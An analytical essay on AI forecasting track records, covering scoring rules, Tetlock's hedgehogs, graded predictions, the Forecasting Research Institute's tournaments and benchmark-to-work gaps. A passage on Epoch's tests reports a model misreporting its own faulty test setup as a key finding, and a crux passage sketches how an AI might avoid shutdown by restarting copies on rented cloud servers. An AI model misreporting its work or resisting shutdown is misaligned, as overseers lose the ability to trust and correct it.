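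When the outcome is 2.5, the well-informed forecaster has a 0.83 chance of having forecast above 2, so a hit is good evidence that someone is not an ordinary careful forecaster. But a well-informed forecaster is only 1.2 times as likely to score a hit as one who overreacts, so how much credit a hit deserves depends mostly on how common well-informed people are in the field.

Extreme forecasts that reflect skill seem to be common among stock analysts. In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, Clement and Tse (2005) classified forecasts of company earnings as bold if they departed from both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, and as herding otherwise. The bold forecasts were more accurate than the herding ones, and Clement and Tse concluded that they contain more of what analysts privately know. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they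 had been accurate before, had more experience, worked for a large brokerage or followed fewer industries.

This is close to the opposite of what Denrell and Fang found, but the two studies measured different things. Clement and Tse's definition of bold can include forecasts much less than 20% from the consensus, and they compared all the bold forecasts, whether or not they came true. Private information is also probably easier to get about earnings than about inflation. An analyst who studies one industry may learn that a factory has closed, while no economist has inside information about the price level. The link with past accuracy also suggests that some analysts are bold because they are good, or because a good record makes it safer to disagree.

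Forecasters of AI benchmarks can resemble these analysts when they hear of laboratory results before others do. A bold forecast based on such news deserves credit, but it is weaker evidence of someone's judgement on questions where nobody has inside information.

### Scoring only the surprises

Even a proper scoring rule can reward overreaction if an analyst applies it only to questions with surprising outcomes. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Forecaster's Dilemma* by simulating 10,000 outcomes in which two thirds of the variance was unpredictable. They compared a forecaster who knew the predictable part of each outcome, one who always forecast the long-run average, and an "extremist" who knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to every forecast.

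| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always forecasts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist has by far the worst record overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Lerch and colleagues point out that always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy if people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe. They cite the admiring press coverage of economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis. They also cite the 2012 manslaughter convictions, later overturned, of six scientists for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake in Italy.

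The distortion is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. As outcomes become more predictable, extreme forecasters lose their advantage even on the highest outcomes.

Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping questions by forecast instead of by outcome. In the worked example, when the overreactor forecasts 2.5, the outcome averages 1.25 and has a 14% chance of exceeding 2. When the careful forecaster forecasts 2.5, the outcome averages 2.5 and that chance is 76%. Analysts can also use scoring rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes and still reward honest forecasts. Under the rules that Lerch and colleagues tried, the extremist came last again.

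Discussions of AI forecasting often compare forecasters on outcomes that are famous because they surprised people, such as the olympiad gold medal and the 2022 MATH score. This favors anyone who expected rapid progress everywhere. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts led on four surprising AI outcomes but did about as well as superforecasters across all 38 resolved questions. A fairer test is how often a person's forecasts of rapid progress came true.

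### When the careful start from the wrong place

The worked example assumes that careful forecasters are right about the average outcome. Suppose instead that the true mean is 2 and they still assume it is 0. They go on halving every signal, and their forecasts are now too low by 1 on average:

careful: mean squared error = 1² + 0.5 = 1.5

overreactor: mean squared error = 1

The overreactor now does better. For a true mean of m, the careful forecaster's error is m²/4 + 0.5, which exceeds the overreactor's when m is greater than √2, or about 1.4. The shared assumption therefore has to be wrong by more than about 1.4 times the usual spread of outcomes for the overreactor to be more accurate.

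Overreactors do better here without any special knowledge, because trusting the signal completely reduces the error from a wrong starting assumption. Someone who knew that the mean was 2 and halved only the signal's distance from 2 would have an error of 0.5, smaller than either group's. Once careful forecasters learn the new mean, they are again more accurate than overreactors.

AI progress has resembled each version of the model at different times. Forecasters were far too low on MATH and MMLU in 2021. The Metaculus crowd was about right by 2023, and AI Digest's respondents were close on most benchmarks for 2025. But the LEAP panel's forecasts of time horizons for 2026 look too low.

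The 2022 tournament allows a rough check of whether the consensus was wrong enough for an overreactor to beat it. In the model, an overreactor beats a careful forecaster when outcomes exceed the careful forecaster's expectation by an average of more than one standard deviation of that forecaster's own uncertainty. Superforecasters gave the MATH result a probability of 9.3%, which puts it 1.3 standard deviations above what they expected if their uncertainty followed a bell curve. The average over the four AI outcomes was 1.4 for the superforecasters and 0.75 for the domain experts. By this measure, an overreactor would have beaten the superforecasters but not the experts. The estimate is biased towards a large error, because these four questions stood out as surprises, and their outcomes were far from independent.

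A starting point can also be too high, as it was for hydrogen and carbon capture in the same tournament. This favors forecasters who expect less progress.

Halperin and Mazlish studied average survey expectations about the economy in 89 countries, some going back to 1989. These forecasters also responded too little to news when predicting up to a year ahead, but they responded too much when predicting two or more years ahead. At every horizon, unusually high or low forecasts were too extreme. If AI forecasts follow the same pattern, the consensus on next year's benchmarks will lag behind the news, which helps bold forecasters, but the boldest forecasts will still overshoot.

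A consensus can be too timid for a statistical reason as well. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain that an average of many people's probabilities comes closer to reality when an analyst pushes it towards 0 or 1. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and three people each have separate evidence that raises its probability to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had all three pieces of evidence would multiply the odds:

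(0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7, or a probability of about 93%

A forecaster who says 93% here looks extreme and is right. But the correction only pushes a forecast further in the direction the group already leans. It would have lowered the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for an olympiad gold medal by July 2025 and made their score worse.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a similar mix of brilliant successes and poor average accuracy among political experts. He followed 284 of them for almost twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment*. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007) gives the number of forecasts as 28,000, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives it as more than 82,000. The totals agree if the larger one counts each probability separately, because the experts usually had to assign probabilities to three possible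 outcomes.

Tetlock borrowed the terms "foxes" and "hedgehogs" from the essayist Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and try to explain everything with it, while foxes know many small things, take ideas from anywhere and doubt grand theories. Foxes were clearly more accurate than hedgehogs. Forecasters' political leanings and their optimism or pessimism made no difference to accuracy. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions, and knowing more about a subject made their forecasts worse, because they used the knowledge to justify increasingly extreme predictions.

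Hedgehogs nevertheless made a disproportionate number of the most far-sighted predictions. Some foresaw the civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. But hedgehogs also predicted a global depression, nuclear attacks by developing countries and a Dow Jones index of 36,000. Tetlock's best example is Winston Churchill, who warned about Nazi Germany from 1933, when most British politicians disagreed. Churchill opposed self-government for India just as firmly, and once compared Gandhi to Hitler. Tetlock thinks Churchill reached both judgements in the same way, by seeing each man as a threat to the British Empire.

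In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, Collins reports that after surprises, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that their own earlier probabilities required, and hedgehogs by 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs changed their estimates in the wrong direction. Simple rules that predicted the recent past would continue beat both types of expert, much as trend extrapolation is hard to beat on AI benchmarks.

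Hedgehogs were much more accurate as a group than individually. Their average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' average and beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because extreme errors in different directions cancelled out. Averaging would help less with AI forecasters who share the same big idea. If more computing power stopped producing more capable systems, forecasters who all expected those gains to continue would err in the same direction.

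But an extreme forecaster isn't necessarily a hedgehog. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates for advanced AI later in 2025, then moved them earlier in 2026, as a fox would. Their views stayed far from the consensus throughout. Someone who has insisted for years that language models can only imitate may be a hedgehog with quite ordinary forecasts. Tetlock's results suggest that frequent revisions are a better sign of accuracy than never revising, though they don't show that a forecaster is accurate.

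Tetlock's results are also averages, so an individual hedgehog's big idea could still be correct. Some hedgehogs in the study argued that the questions covered too short a period to show whether their theories were right. Collins answers that the hedgehogs disagreed with one another, so only a few could be right about any long-term trend. That is a good reason to distrust a hedgehog picked at random, but a weaker reason to distrust one who has used a theory to make many correct forecasts on questions that others chose, provided that someone also recorded the wrong forecasts.

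The foxes overestimated probabilities when they considered many specific scenarios. Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, then divided the possible futures into many specific branches and asked for the probability of each. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and for foxes it was 2.09. Even when the probabilities were scaled to add up to 1, foxes were no more accurate than hedgehogs. Vivid, detailed AI scenarios may therefore lead open-minded readers to give bold claims too much credit.

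### Bold forecasts about AI that missed

A fair account of extreme AI forecasters has to include their misses, and checking what they said can change whether a forecast counts as a miss. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. On this account, the 1988 forecast looks like a clear failure.

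The forecast in *Mind Children* is more careful. Moravec (1988) expected machines to match humans within forty years, or by about 2028. His 2010 date was for hardware. He estimated that a humanlike computer would need ten trillion operations a second, and that if past improvement continued, a $10 million supercomputer would provide this before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. On this reading, the forecast of human-level AI has more than a year left, and it may prove more accurate than most forecasts made since.

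The calculation behind the forecast was less accurate than the date suggests. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec explains that a later estimate, based on the brain's volume instead of its number of neurons, raised the computing requirement to 100 trillion operations a second. The price of computing was also falling faster than before. These two large corrections roughly cancelled out, so the $1,000 machine was still due around 2030. If human-level AI arrives around 2028, Moravec will deserve more credit for the date than for the reasoning.

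A forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was more clearly wrong. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he urged people to stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, then added that it might take ten. In 2021, hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

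Tetlock's experts often defended themselves by saying they had been nearly right or only early. Collins notes that they almost never made the same allowance for their opponents. Others said they had made "the right mistake", since it was safer to overestimate a danger. Tetlock adjusted the scoring in several ways to account for these defences, and the hedgehogs still did worse.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. By September 2025 the 90% claim was not true of the software industry as a whole. Amodei said the following month that it was true inside Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. His original statement didn't specify whose code it meant, so whether the forecast came true depends on how generously it is read.

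In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. He gave no test for this, but by most standards it did not happen. In November 2026 the best models still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

People who expected AI to disappoint have been wrong too. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. Less than four months later, Google's Minerva scored far higher than earlier models on the MATH benchmark. The essay is hard to score as a forecast, because it gave no date or benchmark and was mainly about reliability and understanding. The economist Bryan Caplan made a more specific forecast in early 2023, when he bet that no AI would get A grades on five out of six of his exams before the end of January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on one of them within a few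 months.

This list cannot show how often bold forecasters are wrong. Hinton's and Musk's claims are well known because both men are famous, the claims were striking, and critics repeat the ones that failed. Collecting famous misses makes bold forecasters look less accurate than they are, just as collecting famous hits makes them look more accurate. The misses do show that a good reputation and deep knowledge of the field don't prevent large errors about dates.

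We can avoid the selection effect by scoring only the forecasts that people made after they became known for an earlier success. Readers noticed Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario partly because so much of it came true, and less accurate scenarios from that year may have been forgotten. Kokotajlo was already known when he and his colleagues published AI 2027, so anyone could have decided to grade it before seeing how it turned out. Actual progress has been 0.65 to 0.9 times as fast as AI 2027 forecast, depending on the date and method of grading, and this result is better evidence of skill than the accuracy of the 2021 scenario. Cotra's third place in the 2025 survey also avoids the effect if readers were already following Cotra because of bio anchors, though the forecasts in that report had been too slow.

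### A complete register of forecasts

The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, has a graded record of its predictions, which most bold forecasters lack. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The writers do not change the wording after publication, and they grade every prediction in the next edition. Of the predictions they made from 2018 to 2025, 69 have passed their deadlines, and they count 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses.

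| Year of prediction | Graded | Hits | Partly right | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The hit rate across the 69 predictions is 48%, or 57% if a partly right prediction counts as half. Using only the predictions from 2019 would give 67%, and using only those from 2025 would give 20%. Even with all 69, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 60%, if the predictions are independent.

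In July 2026 the writers divided most of the predictions from 2018 to 2024 by topic. Counting half credit, the predictions scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment. The geopolitics and investment figures rest on only four predictions each, so they may mean little. But the pattern matches the grades for AI 2027 and for Aschenbrenner's essay, where predictions about technology were more accurate than those about governments.

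Many of the missed predictions were too early. In 2018 the writers predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Their 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model was also too early. Hinton excused himself by saying he was right about the direction, but the writers don't, because a prediction for the next year has to come true in that year. One of their worst misses was too sceptical. They expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off, and it didn't.

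The writers grade themselves, which is a weakness, but they publish a reason for every verdict so that others can dispute it. The lack of probabilities is a bigger obstacle to measuring their skill. They say most of their predictions concern events with a low base rate, but they don't estimate how low. If such events happen 20% of the time, chance would have produced about 14 hits, and 33 would be strong evidence of skill, but a base rate of 45% would have produced about 31 hits by chance.

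## Whether accuracy on benchmarks carries over to long-range claims

Some forecasters may be skilled at predicting AI benchmarks. The fourth premise of the argument from track record is that this skill transfers to claims nobody can check yet, such as when superintelligence will arrive or whether AI will cause a catastrophe. There is little direct evidence that it does. In the 2022 tournament, the more accurate forecasters' views about long-term risk did not differ noticeably from those of the less accurate ones. People who disagree about AI's long-term future also often expect similar benchmark results, and when they do, the results can't show which of them is right.

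### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

Once 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared each quarter's median estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so knowing who had been most accurate would not have helped anyone decide whether to worry more or less about these risks.

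This result is weak evidence against transfer. With 169 participants, a correlation has to be about 0.15 or more to be statistically significant. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions, and it makes any real correlation look smaller:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. If reliability were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would be measured as about 0.15, and a tournament of this size would fail to detect it about half the time.

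The mix of questions probably hid some differences too. Many of the 38 questions were about subjects such as nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy. A participant who expected every technology to advance quickly would have done well on AI, badly on hydrogen and carbon capture, and about average overall. The superforecasters and domain experts had almost the same overall accuracy, despite the largest known division of opinion about risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, while the median superforecaster gave it 1%.

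On the AI benchmarks alone, the experts were more accurate, and they were also more worried about AI. Their worry doesn't seem to explain their greater accuracy, because Karger and colleagues found that the most and least worried participants had similar short-range forecasts.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows the true risk, so the institute could compare participants' accuracy only with their opinions about it. Even a strong correlation would have shown only what accurate participants believe, not whether they are right. If skill does transfer, the most accurate participants should also agree with one another more than the rest do, but comparing medians can't show whether they do.

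Estimates of long-term risk may also depend more on the person making them than on AI. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear war as well, which a general expectation of danger could explain but knowledge of machine learning can't. The wording of the question also matters: members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the tournament's participants were probably less easily swayed by wording, since most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Any effect of wording on their answers would also have weakened the correlations.

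A better test will come in 2030, when the next set of questions resolves and the institute can check whether the people who were accurate over two years were also accurate over eight. One question asks whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. The likelihood ratio will favor the experts by a factor of 9 if it happens, but will favor the superforecasters by only 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.09, if it doesn't.

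### Predicting what other people think

The tournament's organisers use the term *intersubjective accuracy* for success at predicting other participants' forecasts. They wanted to find out whether it is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting.

The participants with the best intersubjective accuracy, meaning those who best predicted other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This favours measured forecasters, but it may be partly because their own views are closer to the group's. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone whose estimate is near the group's median can predict that median without much insight. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 30% has to imagine a very different way of thinking to guess that most superforecasters will say about 1%. Until some of the long-range questions resolve,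 nobody can tell whether intersubjective accuracy reflects good judgement or just typical opinions.

A reader of the institute's announcement gave some contrary examples. Samotsvety, the Metaculus crowd and the forecaster Peter Wildeford had all done well in Scott Alexander's forecasting contests, and all gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader acknowledged that the sample was small, that some of these people belong to the same community, and that the examples suited the reader's own views.

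Dropouts may also have affected the results, since about 51% of the experts left the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another reader suggested that the experts willing to spend months discussing the end of the world were unusually open to strange ideas, which would have raised their estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The two groups may therefore disagree partly because of how they were recruited.

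### The search for near-term questions that divide the two sides

Two people who disagree about 2100 may be able to find an earlier event that would bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such events in a spring 2023 project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were all domain experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the Effective Altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

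They spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The main question was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimates hardly converged:

| Group | At the start | At the end |
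|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group's small change came only partly from the discussion. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap between the groups very well, because each side could summarise the other's arguments.

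The participants also proposed *cruxes*, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates as much as possible. For each crux, a participant gave the probability of the event and two estimates of catastrophe, one if the event happened and one if it didn't. These numbers have to be consistent:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if it happens) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if it doesn't)

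The institute illustrates what a fairly good crux looks like with two invented participants, each with a crux of their own:

| | Worried participant | Sceptical participant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe before | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the event | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |

For these two people, learning the answer would be worth only about 5% to 10% as much as learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

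One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. At that rate, it would take about 13 such questions to halve the disagreement, and more if their answers were correlated. The 5% is an average over both possible answers, so a surprising answer could have a larger effect.

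The weakest cruxes matter most for the argument from track record. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes, though people often discuss them as if they would settle the debate. The worried participants cared more about whether researchers could make AI systems follow human intentions. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Both sides also said they would be influenced by whether their peers changed their minds.

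People were predicting their own reactions in 2023, and they may have underestimated how much a few years of rapid progress would affect them. But if they predicted their reactions correctly, even someone who forecast every benchmark correctly would have told the two sides little about the question they disagree on.

Most of the cruxes resolve in 2030, and the one about METR can't resolve "no" before its deadline. A "yes" could be disputed. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked what avoiding shutdown means. It could mean renting computers from several cloud companies and starting a new copy whenever someone switches one off, or breaking into secured computing clusters, which is much harder.

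### Agreement about scores, disagreement about dates

Lifland and Erdil disagree in a similar way, but about dates. They differ mainly over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, so they could give the same forecast for every benchmark and still be decades apart. Erdil did not expect US economic growth even to exceed 5% until around 2055 to 2060.

The supplement on timelines that Lifland co-wrote for AI 2027 separates the two parts of the estimate. One of its methods starts with the date when AI will reach a very high score on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems, and then adds time for the ways in which real research is harder:

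date of automation = date of the high score + time to close the remaining gaps

Epoch AI describes some of these gaps. RE-Bench tasks give clear feedback and involve little work in parallel, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Suppose two people both expect the high score in 2026, but one adds three years for the gaps and arrives at 2029, while the other adds thirty and arrives at 2056. If the score is reached in 2026, both were right about the benchmark, so the result is no reason to prefer either date.

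A similar disagreement divides some of AI 2027's writers from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two sides agree that a single AI system could reach the top of even the benchmarks with AGI in their names, and that high scores are different from practical usefulness. But Narayanan and Kapoor think the gap between scores and usefulness is much larger than the other side does. They expect people to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

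To find out who is right about the gaps, a researcher has to measure how well AI does real work.

### Benchmarks and useful work

Epoch AI tested six AI models on 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standard they expect of a human colleague. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

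A score of 65% on these tasks is a failure, because someone has to find and correct the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much the models it was testing could write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to follow but still produced a cluttered chart. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

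The newer models that Hong tested in November also fell short of that standard, although two of Anthropic's models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Someone who had predicted both index scores perfectly would not have known about this gap.

Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, and other employers may accept rougher work. But Hong and colleagues give general reasons to expect a gap between benchmark scores and performance at real work. Benchmark designers often want to distinguish new models from older ones, so they don't necessarily compare models with people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models for a particular benchmark.

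The gap may also close suddenly. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how a steady improvement in quality can have little practical effect for a long time and then a large one. Epoch AI has already removed the task of making basic charts from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch's staff now use AI for part of that job.

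Results on paid work have changed even faster. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 just over a year later. This increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress on benchmarks leaves real work almost unaffected, but it doesn't prove Lifland right, because freelance projects have clear instructions and a definite end.

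The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that AI is becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. Epoch AI thinks the results of AI Digest's survey largely support this, except for revenue, which grew faster than either side expected.

### The case for transfer

The best reason to expect accuracy on benchmarks to carry over to long-range claims is that many extreme forecasters used the same model of AI progress for both. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner each assumed that growing computing power and better algorithms would keep producing more capable systems, and that AI would eventually speed up its own development. Their forecasts for the next year and for superintelligence both follow from these assumptions. If the near-term forecasts keep coming true, the model and its long-range predictions become more credible.

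A small example shows how this works. Suppose a fast model and a slow model of AI progress seem equally likely. The fast model gave this year's benchmark results a 40% chance and the slow one gave them 10%. After the results, the fast model is four times as likely as the slow one, so its probability is 80%. Now suppose the fast model gives superintelligence by 2035 a 50% chance and the slow one gives it 5%:

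before the results: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5%

after the results: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%

The benchmark results raise the probability of superintelligence by almost half, although nobody has observed anything about superintelligence itself. They do this only because the two models make different predictions about both the benchmark results and superintelligence. Lifland's and Erdil's models may differ only in their predictions about superintelligence, in which case the results would not change its probability.

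The speed of progress also affects other parts of the argument about catastrophe. If AI reaches human level in 2030 instead of 2050, researchers have twenty fewer years to make it safe, and governments have twenty fewer to prepare. A forecaster who is right about speed may therefore be right about one reason for worry, even without special insight into the others.

### The case against transfer

Accuracy on benchmarks may not carry over to long-range claims, mainly because each of these claims also depends on premises that no benchmark tests. The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project disagreed about when AI would far surpass people in every relevant area, how often it would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

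The two groups disagreed much less about whether powerful AI would arrive at all. The worried group gave an 88% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

A simplified calculation shows how much the other premises matter. Suppose both groups give powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100, and a catastrophe then requires three more things to go wrong:

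worried: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 19%

sceptical: 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.11 × 0.11 ≈ 0.12%

The 60% and 11% figures are invented to match the groups' final estimates. If benchmark results convinced the sceptics that powerful AI was certain, their estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. To come close to the worried group's estimate, the sceptics would have to change their minds about the other three steps.

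Those steps also call for a different kind of reasoning. A forecaster can do well on benchmarks by extrapolating trends and following the news, but there are no past AI takeovers to extrapolate from. The worried participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The institute lists as an open question whether people who trust theoretical arguments are more or less accurate forecasters.

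The available evidence also suggests that accuracy on one subject doesn't reliably carry over to another. AI 2027 and Aschenbrenner's essay were more accurate about technology than about politics, although the same people made both kinds of prediction using the same general picture of AI. Most arguments about catastrophe depend partly on how governments react, so these forecasters' long-range claims rely partly on the subject they predicted less accurately.

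The two sides disagreed less when the question covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause at least one of several severe outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing. Benchmark forecasts are also about timing, which somewhat strengthens the case that accuracy on them carries over to long-range claims. But predicting a score one year ahead is a poor test of whether a forecaster can judge if a change will take twenty years or four hundred.

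Accuracy on benchmarks should therefore carry over best to claims that need the fewest extra assumptions. It is most useful for judging forecasts of how capable AI will be in the next few years, less useful for forecasts of when AI will automate research, and of very little use for forecasts of whether humanity will survive.

LEAP may soon allow a better test, because its panellists make many forecasts about AI over several time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 that included LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Some panellists had expected much faster progress than the median, with a quarter of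 the superforecasters predicting at least 60% by 2030. The institute plans to identify the panellists who are most accurate on questions like this and see what they believe about other topics.

It will need many such questions. A reader pointed out that the benchmark's score came from only 15 problems. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, for a total of three different problems, while GPT-5.2 solved five.

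## How far a track record should change trust

The last premise of the argument from track record is that trust should move towards the extreme forecasters. Under Bayes' rule, the evidence so far justifies a modest move. The domain experts' lead on the 2022 tournament's AI questions justifies multiplying the odds on their view of AI progress by roughly three to six. A well-known disagreement about AI winning olympiad gold justifies multiplying the odds by two at most.

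### Bayes' rule

Suppose an observer wants to know whether forecaster A or forecaster B has the better picture of AI progress. After an event that both of them forecast,

odds on A afterwards = odds on A before × (A's probability for what happened / B's probability for it)

The likelihood ratio is the probability A gave the outcome divided by the probability B gave it. If the observer started at even odds between A and B, and A gave the outcome 30% while B gave it 10%, the odds become 3 to 1 in favor of A, or 75%. The observer can then average the two people's next forecasts, with 75% of the weight on A's and 25% on B's.

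Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Eric Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes log odds as units of the strength of evidence. In base 2 the unit is a bit, so a likelihood ratio of 2 is one bit of evidence and a ratio of 8 is three.

The rule only compares A with B, so it leaves out any third person who understands the subject better than either. If both were badly surprised, the one who was slightly less surprised still gains weight.

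### Four AI questions from 2022

The experts' likelihood ratios on the tournament's four AI outcomes are typically about 3, and together they multiply to about 65 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7), or six bits.

Multiplying across the four outcomes overstates the evidence, because the rapid improvement of language models led to all of them. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose everyone agrees that each outcome has an 80% chance if AI progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow, and the groups disagree only about how likely fast progress is. To match their average forecasts of 24.6% and 9.7%, the experts must put the chance of fast progress at about 26% and the superforecasters at about 6%. The likelihood ratio in the experts' favour is then 2.5 after one outcome, 4.0 after two and 4.2 after all four. The last two outcomes add almost nothing because the first two already make it clear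 that progress is fast.

The final ratio depends on the invented numbers. It would be 2.9 if each outcome had a 2% chance under slow progress, and 6.5 if each had a 7% chance. Both are much closer to 3 than to 65.

The table shows how probable the experts' view becomes for observers who started from different odds.

| Odds on the experts' view before | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
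| 1 to 1 | 75% | 80% | 98% |
| 1 to 4 | 43% | 50% | 94% |
| 1 to 20 | 13% | 17% | 76% |

Someone impressed by the superforecasters' record on world events might reasonably have started with odds of 1 to 4 in favor of the experts. A likelihood ratio of 4 moves them to even odds. Anyone who wrongly treats the questions as independent will side with the experts from almost any starting odds.

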